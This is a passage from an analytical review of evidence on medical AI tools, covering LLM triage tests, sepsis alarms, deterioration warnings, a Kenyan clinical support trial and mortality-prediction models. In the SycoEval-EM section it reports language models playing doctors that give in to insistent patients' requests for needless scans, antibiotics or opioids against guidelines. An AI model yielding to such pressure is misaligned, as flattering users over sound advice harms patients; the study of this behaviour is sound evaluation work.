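The replication partly supports OpenAI's objection. In 60% of the prose answers, the advice depended on missing information, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question. A single-prompt test scores only the first reply in such a conversation and treats it as final. But a conversation can also make things worse if the user leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands the reply. Gringras describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used language models for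 medical advice did no better than a control group, although the models identified 94.9% of the conditions when tested without users. OpenAI's objection is therefore a good reason to test whole conversations, though the results wouldn't necessarily be better.

Healthcare Brew (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment. That matters less for triage, because a user who asks how soon to see a doctor may act on the answer without any diagnosis.

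### Unneeded visits, tests and prescriptions

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases that included posts from a medical forum, messages from cancer patients and exam questions. For each case, the model answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a resource such as a blood test, a scan or a referral. Three physicians read each case, and the majority answer was treated as correct.

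Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. A general tendency to answer "no", like the one that complicates the moral dilemmas, doesn't easily explain this, because the models leaned towards more care in all three questions, while "no" means more care only in the question about staying at home and less care in the other two.

Overall accuracy partly hid the problem. On whether patients needed a visit, Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the physicians' majority in 89.5% of cases. But giving equal weight to the group that needed a visit and the group that didn't lowers its accuracy to 69%, compared with 92.5% for individual physicians. The model must have done far worse with one group, probably the patients who could have stayed at home, since the models generally recommended too much care.

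Gourabathina and colleagues also rewrote the cases to change the patient's gender or tone. A "colourful" version might say that a pain was really bad, and an uncertain one might add "I think" or "maybe". For a fairer comparison, they repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over the rewrites, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Some of the models' answers shifted towards too little care, so a model that usually recommends too much care can still fail to recommend care that a patient needs because of how she writes.

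All five models were old by the time the results appeared, and most were fairly small. The yes/no format may also exaggerate how often the models recommend unnecessary care. A doctor can tell someone with a mild rash to wait a week and come in if it spreads, but a model that has to answer yes or no may reasonably recommend a visit as the safer option.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients can also get too much care by asking for it. Nineteen models each played an emergency doctor, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a patient who wanted a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for simple back pain. Guidelines advise against all three, and the doctor models' instructions included those guidelines. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, for example by expressing fear of a brain tumour or mentioning a supposed study.

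The models agreed to the scan in 44% of conversations, the antibiotics in 38% and the opioids in 27%. These rates varied enormously with the model playing the doctor but little with the patient's tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini agreed to none of the requests, while Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to all of them. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of the scans.

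Peng and colleagues suggest that the models resist opioids more because opioids' harms are vivid and immediate, whereas a needless scan does harm through radiation or a chance finding that leads to more procedures. If so, a harm of intervention may affect a model's advice more when people write about it more often. The study didn't test this explanation.

The study also doesn't establish that these models favour treatment. Every simulated patient wanted more care than she needed, so a model that gives in to users would have looked like one that over-treats. If a patient refused to go to hospital during a heart attack, giving in could lead to a harm of omission. A doctor model that turned down every request would have got a perfect score, even if it would also refuse a scan to someone with signs of a brain haemorrhage.

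### Why the tests disagree

The tests differ in who asks, what kind of answer the model gives and what the researchers count as a mistake:

| Test | Who asks | Form of the answer | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | A doctor | Written plan | Needed actions missing |
| Gringras | A patient or a doctor | Prose | Patients get less information |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | A patient | One of four letters | Errors in both directions |
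| Gourabathina and colleagues | No particular user | Three yes/no answers | Unneeded visits and tests |
| Peng and colleagues | An insistent patient | Ten-exchange conversation | Some models give in |

The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A NOHARM case has about 42 possible actions, so a model has many chances to leave something out. Gourabathina and colleagues' test has only three questions, and the model has to answer all of them, so it can be wrong only about whether the patient needs care. Both results can hold for the same model, which may recommend a visit too readily and then give the doctor an incomplete plan for it.

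The studies' scoring methods add to the difference. If a model recommends a harmless but useless blood test, NOHARM's physicians may rate it in the middle of their scale, where it doesn't count as a harmful error, but Gourabathina and colleagues would count it as unnecessary care.

The alprazolam case shows how one answer can be judged both to omit needed care and to recommend unnecessary care. Opus didn't give the patient a schedule, which was a harmful omission by its own grading. It also told her she could go to an emergency department for a prescription, which a researcher would call unnecessary care if they thought a pharmacist or GP could have solved the problem.

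Whether the user is a doctor or a patient also matters. A chatbot can tell a doctor to examine the patient, but it often has to refer a patient to someone who can examine her. Patients would therefore get more referrals and less detail than doctors, even if the model estimated the risks in the same way for both. This difference doesn't explain NOHARM's omissions, because all the questions there come from doctors.

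The models' age is a less convincing explanation. Gourabathina and colleagues used older models than Wu and colleagues did, so newer models might recommend less unnecessary care. But Peng and colleagues found no consistent improvement with newer models. GPT-4.1-nano complied with 9% of requests, while the newer GPT-5-mini complied with 47%. Nobody has yet run the same old and new models through both kinds of test to separate the effect of age from that of format.

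A developer who tests only for missed care, or only for unnecessary care, could easily make the other problem worse. Wu and colleagues found that general-purpose models scored higher when the prompt asked for complete recommendations, while the clinical tools scored lower. Before adding such an instruction, a developer should also test it on cases where the patient could safely stay at home, because a model that lists more actions may send more of these patients to a doctor.

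## Evidence from deployed alarms and triage tools

Written test cases can show what software recommends, but not whether patients do better when clinicians use it. Sepsis alarms have run on hospital wards for years, so researchers can compare deaths and complications with and without them. But many studies measure only the alarms' errors, or only how quickly patients got antibiotics.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

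Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US institute that helped fund the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts for 18% of patients. That implies about 6,900 alerts, of which about 840 were correct, or seven false alarms for every case caught.

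That ratio would be just good enough on the imaginary ward of 1,000, where a missed case is as bad as nine needless treatments. But doctors had already noticed most of the patients the model caught. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that only 7% of sepsis patients, about 180 people, had been missed by a clinician and identified by the model. If only those patients could benefit, there were about 34 false alarms for each of them.

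The model's design partly explains this. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. An alarm that fires because a doctor has ordered antibiotics comes too late to prompt the order. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 comment, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

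Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, setting the cut-off at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before onset. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new version therefore raises about three to seven false alarms for each case it catches.

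The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore unintentionally end up with a very different balance of missed cases and false alarms.

Even the error counts are less reliable than they look, because Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a needless alert prompts a doctor to do both, and the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm counts as a success. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a missed case. Both problems make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge them, but point out that recorded sepsis didn't become more common after the new model arrived. They didn't study whether the alerts helped patients.

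### TREWS and the patients whose alerts waited

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, did much better on false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, so there were fewer than two false alarms for each confirmed case. One reason may be that the version at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, as clinicians had requested. That reduces false alarms but delays some warnings.

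The main TREWS study, published in 2022, linked the alarm to fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert waited longer. The comparison wasn't randomised. A ward that takes four hours to answer an alert may be short of staff and slow with everything else, so its patients might have died more often even if there had been no alarm. The study also couldn't show what happened to patients with sepsis for whom TREWS raised no alert, because both groups had set off the alarm.

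### The SCREEN trial

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues avoided both problems in SCREEN, a randomised trial at five Saudi hospitals, published in 2025. Their alarm used qSOFA, the three-sign score that would not have flagged the woman with the new hip. It fired when a patient had at least two of the signs within 12 hours. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software ran on all 45 wards from the start but kept its alerts hidden. Every two months, five more wards, in random order, began showing the alerts to nurses and doctors. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

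The trial included 60,055 patients, and the alarm fired for 4,299 of the 29,442 on wards that showed alerts. These are some of the results, from a detailed summary by Critical Care Reviews:

| Outcome | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio | Implied change with alerts shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 | About 140 fewer |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 | About 200 more |
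| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 | About 40 more |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 | About 40 more |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 | About 70 fewer |

(The last column applies the adjusted ratio to the rate on wards with hidden alerts. The ratio is a relative risk for deaths and an odds ratio for the other outcomes.)

The death rates were almost identical before adjustment, and the 15% reduction appeared only after it. There was good reason to adjust, because wards showed alerts mostly in the later months of the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. More patients in the alert group therefore had COVID-19 (11.8%, compared with 5.2%) or weakened immune systems. If the alert group was sicker, equal death rates would mean that the alerts helped. But the result then depends on how well a statistical model separated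 the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

The changes in care also seem too small to explain 140 fewer deaths. Among patients who set off the alarm, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. The share given new antibiotics during their stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%. These increases amount to roughly 330 more patients on fluids and 370 more on antibiotics. Even if these were all different people, the alarm would have had to save one life for every five extra patients treated. It didn't clearly change how often patients went to intensive care or how often staff called the rapid response team, which comes to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. The alerts may have led nurses to watch patients more closely, which these figures wouldn't capture, but a true effect smaller than 15% seems more likely.

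Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the journal article for emphasising the relative reduction. It also criticises the article's conclusion that the alerts reduced "90 day mortality", because the trial counted only deaths in hospital and missed those after discharge.

SCREEN is still unusually informative because it also looked for harms of intervention. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, so its increase is consistent with the alarm leading to some needless courses. The fall in resistant bacteria suggests the opposite, and the average number of days without antibiotics hardly changed. The increase in dialysis is harder to interpret. Extra treatment may have damaged some patients' kidneys, but patients saved by the alarm may also have lived long enough to need dialysis.

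If the adjusted figures are right, and leaving aside the smaller changes, the alarm was worth having if starting dialysis is less than 0.7 times as bad as dying. For someone who counts harms of intervention double, the threshold is 0.35. Starting dialysis might still be less bad than that, so the two views needn't disagree about the alarm. If the unadjusted death rates are closer to the truth, the alarm saved nobody and may have harmed some patients, and both views would reject it.

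### Faster antibiotics as a measure of success

Many other trials measured how fast patients got treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in 2019, in which Epic's first model also sped up antibiotics. This result is surprising because the model did so badly in Michigan, but an alarm that misses many cases can still help some of the patients it catches.

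Faster treatment is a good measure of a sepsis alarm only if earlier antibiotics help the patients who get them. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) examined this in 34,087 patients. About 40% had only possible sepsis. Very few of them went on to develop sepsis, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. The study was observational, so it can't establish how long a doctor may safely wait. But a trial that counts every early dose as a success credits the alarm even when the patient didn't need the drug.

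A language model can also improve compliance without a visible benefit to patients. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested giving doctors quick feedback on whether they had followed the US government's standard for sepsis care. Clinical Trials Arena reports compliance of 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but no significant difference in intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed a real effect on deaths.

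Larger British studies did find fewer deaths, but they were not randomised. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by an alert were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour and had a 14% lower relative risk of dying in hospital. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used records of 718,000 patients from several NHS hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced their screening tools, but the odds also fell in a group that introduced only electronic records. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three groups with a screening tool.

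### Warnings of general deterioration

CONCERN, a warning system developed with Columbia University, uses nurses' behaviour instead of relying mainly on vital signs. Worried nurses tend to check a patient more often and write more notes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly risk score. Nurses and doctors see the score as a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list, and the system never interrupts them.

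In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the system's icon or not and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The death rate was 0.55% on units with the icon and 0.95% on units without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjustment, patients on units with the icon had a 36% lower risk of death and an 8% lower risk of sepsis, but a 25% higher risk of unexpected transfer to intensive care.

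These transfers may be how CONCERN saved lives, but some may have been needless, and the trial doesn't separate the two. The transfers also affect the count of deaths. In their survival analysis, Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first bad event, so a patient who died in intensive care after an unexpected transfer counted only as a transfer. If the icon led staff to transfer more patients who later died anyway, the death count would fall without anybody living longer. This probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, but it is a reason to count all deaths, including those after a transfer.

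Other systems send their warnings straight to the rapid response team. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covered 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Of the patients whose alerts went to the team, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a newer study by Nahass and colleagues in which software called the team without waiting for a nurse to decide. The team went out more often and fewer patients died.

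### Emergency triage

Software can also help decide who is seen first in an emergency department. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage with AI or remote assessment. In the four studies they could pool, AI models ranked adult patients by risk of critical illness quite well, with an area under the curve of 0.87. But a hospital also has to choose a cut-off, and depending on that choice, the same ranking can lead to many missed cases and few false alarms, or the reverse.

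Ashour and El-Banna therefore modelled 10,000 emergency visits and projected that AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations. If the low ends of these ranges occur together, or the high ends do, there are between three and four extra false escalations for each avoided miss. Pairing the fewest avoided misses with the most false escalations raises the ratio to ten to one, and the opposite pairing lowers it to about 1.2 to one.

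An emergency department that considers a missed critical illness nine times as bad as a false escalation would gain between 63 and 222 units per 10,000 visits if the ranges line up in this way. It would lose 12 units under the least favourable combination. If each false escalation counts as 2 units of harm instead of 1, the gain when the ranges line up shrinks to between 18 and 102 units, so the tool still looks worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

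All of these figures, including the 12 patients saved and the 45 escalated needlessly, are projections rather than observed outcomes, and they depend on assumed cut-offs and an assumed rate of critical illness. A false escalation might also do more harm in a full department, where it keeps someone else waiting, than in a quiet one.

Most of the observed results in the review concern waiting. Studies of remote triage reported that patients had their first assessment 15% to 40% sooner, and that the share who left before anyone saw them fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. Leaving early can be dangerous, as it was for Michael Darnley, whose head injury worsened after he left. But these studies don't show how many of the patients who stayed needed treatment. Symptom checkers for patients generally erred toward false alarms rather than missed emergencies, so a hospital that adopts one may also see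 more people who could have stayed at home.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check their notes during the visit and flag possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

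*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a first study at Penda, found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda's scale, these reductions would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Such errors can harm patients through a failure to act, such as missing an infection, or through unnecessary action, such as prescribing an antibiotic for a cold.

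A later trial tested whether patients recovered better when clinicians had the tool. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to epocrates, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others, a difference chance could easily explain. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar.

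The officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may change few outcomes within two weeks. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. If the two groups were about the same size, the data are consistent with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures to 0.8 points more. Accounting for the fact that each officer treated many patients would widen that range.

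Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate. They linked no serious adverse event to the tool. Alastair Denniston, quoted in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, says this shows that AI can fit safely into real clinical work. That conclusion is fair for common harms, but a serious harm that occurs in one of every 2,000 visits could easily not have occurred among the roughly 4,800 patients in the AI group. A review of alerts also can't find dangerous cases that the tool didn't flag. The comparison of treatment failures includes those cases but doesn't identify them.

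ReachMD reports that antibiotic-related costs were lower with AI Consult. If this means fewer needless prescriptions, the tool reduced one harm of intervention while helping officers avoid omissions.

### Which harms the studies counted

Total deaths include deaths from drug reactions as well as from untreated sepsis. Researchers find nonfatal injuries only if they look for them, and they have looked more often for late treatment than for needless treatment.

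| Study | Missed or late care | Harm or waste from acting | Includes patients without alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epic in Michigan | Missed cases | False alarms, but not their effects | Yes |
| TREWS | Deaths, time to antibiotics | False alarms, but not their effects | Not in the comparison of deaths |
| SCREEN | Deaths | Gut infections, resistant bacteria, dialysis | Yes |
| Thai alert trial | Time to antibiotics | None | Yes |
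| CONCERN | Deaths, sepsis, cardiac arrests | Intensive care transfers, needed or not | Yes |
| Triage review | Projected misses | Projected false escalations | Yes, but only in a model |
| AI Consult trial | Treatment failures | Treatment failures, unsafe alerts | Yes |

SCREEN and the AI Consult trial come closest to comparing both kinds of harm in patients. The Michigan study and the triage review compare both kinds of error, which helps in choosing a cut-off but requires an assumption about how much harm each error does. On the Thai trial's measure of speed, an alarm can only look better as it prompts more treatment.

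### Alert fatigue and automation bias

An alarm can help only if somebody responds to it, and too many false alarms make that less likely. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model's errors. On the SCREEN wards, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of flagged patients, though the protocol required them to do so for every flagged patient. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, since clicking to acknowledge an alert takes less thought than evaluating a patient for sepsis.

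Alert fatigue can change which cut-off is best, even for someone who counts all harms equally. On the imaginary ward, the original alert fires 230 times and produces a gain of 170 units, while the stricter cut-off fires 50 times and produces 150. Those figures assume that doctors act on every alert. If they act on 60% of the 230 alerts but 80% of the 50, the gains fall to 102 and 120 units, making the stricter cut-off better. This calculation assumes that they ignore alerts at random. If experienced nurses can tell which alerts are false, ignoring some of them helps.

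Repeated alerts for the same patient add to the burden. Wong and colleagues looked at every score above the cut-off, not just each patient's first, and found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 such scores to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it didn't make the remaining ones more accurate, and a patient who gets sicker during those eight hours won't set off another.

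Automation bias leads clinicians to make the opposite mistake of following advice they should have questioned. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which even poor recommendations from a machine-learning system influenced clinicians' choice of treatment. They also cite evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. AI Consult may provide some of this protection because the officer starts writing up the patient before the model's comments appear, but a sepsis alarm that appears before the doctor has seen the patient provides none.

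Staff on the same ward can trust alerts too little or too much. A nurse may dismiss the tenth alert of the night without reading it, and a junior doctor may start antibiotics because the next alert recommended them. The alarm trials measured the combined result, so they can't show how much of the extra treatment came from too much trust or how much of the missed benefit came from too little.

### Patients who set off no alert

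Karraz and Shahin hypothesize that clinicians show "AI omission trust", taking an alarm's silence as reassurance no matter how many cases it misses. In their example, a radiology program finds 95% of lung nodules. If it reports nothing, the radiologist may look less carefully and miss a nodule among the other 5%. Asking radiologists to record their own opinion before seeing a positive finding wouldn't help, because there is no finding to trigger the request. The hospital's records would show the missed nodule as a human error, with no sign that the software contributed.

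Karraz and Shahin base this on psychological theory, not measurements, and none of the trials described here measured the effect separately. It is plausible, but clinicians are sometimes right to take some comfort when there is no alert. On the imaginary ward, 5% of all patients have sepsis but only 1.3% of those without an alert do, so a nurse can reasonably worry less about them. In the Michigan study, 6.6% of all hospital stays involved sepsis, and so did 5.4% of those without an alert, so the lack of an alert there should have reassured almost nobody.

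Software companies can make the absence of an alert sound more informative than it is. At one of the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, 97% of the patients whom Epic's second model didn't flag were free of sepsis, but so were about 94% of all patients there. Sometimes the model has no reliable score for a patient. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of the sepsis cases met the criteria in that period. Someone who sees no alert for such a patient may think the model has rated her as low risk, when it hasn't assessed her reliably.

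Karraz and Shahin expect the problem to get worse as clinicians come to trust an alarm more. A more accurate alarm can still be safer overall. If a new version catches 95% of the 50 sepsis cases on the ward instead of 80%, the number it misses falls from 10 to 2.5 on average. Misplaced reassurance would have to make each missed case four times as harmful to cancel that gain.

Arabi and colleagues' design could be used to test whether staff read an alarm's silence as reassurance. Their software ran on every ward, so researchers could compare patients who had sepsis but never met the conditions for an alert on wards where staff could see the alarm and wards where they couldn't. If silence reassures staff, these patients should wait longer for antibiotics where the alarm was visible. The comparison would need the same adjustment for the pandemic as the death rates, and researchers would have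 to identify sepsis from something other than doctors' decisions to treat it. CONCERN offers another test, because its green icon explicitly marks a patient as low risk.

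## Evidence from tools that support limiting treatment

Sepsis alarms mostly prompt more treatment, but other software prompts less, usually by predicting that a patient will die soon. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than to cure. A doctor can use such a prediction as a reason to ask what the patient wants or, much more dangerously, to decide that a treatment isn't worth giving.

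### Prompts to talk about a patient's wishes

Many people receive treatment near death without anyone asking whether they want it. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that only 37% of seriously ill older adults have discussed their goals with a physician, and that these conversations happen an average of 33 days before death.

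Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, tested whether software could prompt more of these conversations at nine cancer clinics in one Pennsylvania health system. A machine-learning model flagged patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians got a weekly list of flagged patients with upcoming appointments, and a text reminder on the morning of each visit unless they opted out. A weekly email also compared how often they and their colleagues held such conversations. The clinics started in random order, four weeks apart, in a stepped-wedge design like that of the SCREEN trial. The results cover 20,506 patients over 40 weeks:

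| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation recorded, visits by flagged patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation recorded, visits by other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The increase in conversations is large, but the model may not have caused all of it. Conversations also became more common among patients it hadn't flagged, probably because the emails covered everybody. The trial had no group that got the emails without the flags.

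The fall in late cancer treatment is less certain. The reduction in the odds was 30% based on the raw rates, but 75% after adjustment for clinic and time period. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had such treatment, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Among flagged patients alone, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which chance could explain. Intensive care and hospice use hardly changed.

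The flags also predicted death poorly. Of the 2,261 flagged patients, 795 (35%) died by the end of the study, as did 622 patients without a flag. This accuracy is acceptable when a flag only prompts a conversation, because a patient who lives for years loses little by having said what matters to her, but it is far too low to justify stopping treatment.

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial of two additions to the text reminders. All 4,450 patients had clinicians who got reminders. Some clinicians also got comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients got a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. Within six months, 11.2% of patients in the reminders-only group and 14.1% in the group with both additions had a recorded conversation, a barely statistically significant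 difference. Neither addition helped by itself, and aggressive care near death didn't clearly change.

Changing the default had a bigger effect. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 clinics in Tennessee and studied 562 patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers. A simple points score identified patients who might benefit from palliative care. If the oncologist didn't object within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit. In these clinics, 44% of patients saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8% in the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6 of 92 in the clinics using the default had cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 in the others. Quality of life didn't clearly differ, but only 78 patients completed the survey at 24 weeks.

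A tool that only gives doctors another form to complete may have much less effect. In the 2026 study *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care*, oncologists completed a digital assessment at each visit, and the share of patients they referred went from 20% to 21%.

### Less treatment and unwanted treatment

Unwanted treatment at the end of life is a serious harm of intervention. A woman who spends her last two weeks sick from chemotherapy she would have refused can't get those weeks back. Prompts could prevent this while leaving the decision to her. In Parikh and colleagues' trial, more than a third of the patients whose oncologists had allowed the referral turned it down, so the default still left patients a choice.

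However, these trials measured whether patients got less treatment, not whether they avoided treatment they didn't want. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 62% of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. For some of them, chemotherapy in the last two weeks may have been what they chose. A better test would compare each patient's stated wishes with the care they got.

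Counting treatment only among people who died can also hide harm. Suppose a drug would keep a man alive for another year, but he stops taking it after a discouraging conversation and dies in two months. He counts as a success because he had no cancer drugs in his last 14 days. His earlier death may not be a mistake if he understood the choice and preferred to spend the time at home, but he would count as a success even if he stopped because the prediction was wrong.

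The best evidence against this is that survival didn't differ in Parikh and colleagues' trial. Within 24 weeks, 31.1% of patients died in the clinics with default referrals and 32.7% in the other clinics. But the trial was small, and these figures are consistent with up to about six extra deaths per 100 patients.

### How a prediction of death can confirm itself

Unlike a conversation, a rule that stops treatment below some predicted chance of survival doesn't let the patient reject what the model's prediction seems to imply. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a coma patient called Chris. Tests of brain activity predict a poor outcome, and the doctors believe the prediction and withdraw life support. Chris dies, so the prediction comes true whether or not Chris would have recovered. Afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the prediction led to a death that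 could have been avoided or changed only the way Chris died.

Suppose that an intensive care unit has 200 patients, half of them with a worrying brain scan. When doctors treat everybody, 60 of the 100 patients with a normal scan survive, and so do 20 of the other 100. A model trained on these results correctly estimates the chances of survival at 60% and 20%. The hospital then stops treatment for anyone whose predicted chance is below 25%, and all but one of those patients die. These are the results for the next 200 patients:

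| | Everybody treated | Treatment stopped below 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with a normal scan | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with a worrying scan | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 140 of 200 | 159 of 200 |
| Area under the curve | 0.71 | 0.85 |

(A prediction counts as correct if the patient survives after an estimate above 50%, or dies after one below it.)

The new rule has killed 19 people who would have lived, and the model now looks more accurate by both measures.

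*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model's predictions to limit treatment can harm patients without lowering the model's area under the curve. In the proof, two groups of patients all used to get a treatment, but the hospital now treats only the group with the better predicted survival. If the mix of patients stays the same and the treatment never lowers either group's chance of survival, the area under the curve must stay the same or rise. The change still harms patients whenever the treatment was helping the group that lost it.

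In this setting, a rising area under the curve is a sign of harm. The patients who still get treatment do as well as before, so the model can separate the groups better only if the other patients do worse. The proof holds regardless of how accurate the model was originally.

Their medical example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients needless side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. This excludes people with fast-growing tumours, who die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

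A successful tool can also look as if it has failed. If doctors give a preventive drug to people predicted to be at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, fewer of the predicted heart attacks occur. The tool's area under the curve falls, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might remove a tool that was saving lives.

Calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, is more informative. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. In the intensive care example, the model predicted that 20% of patients with a worrying scan would survive, but 1% did, so a hospital that checks calibration would notice that something had changed. But its staff might conclude that the model was too optimistic. If they retrained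 it on the new records, it would predict a 1% chance of survival for these patients, which would look perfectly calibrated and make treatment seem pointless.

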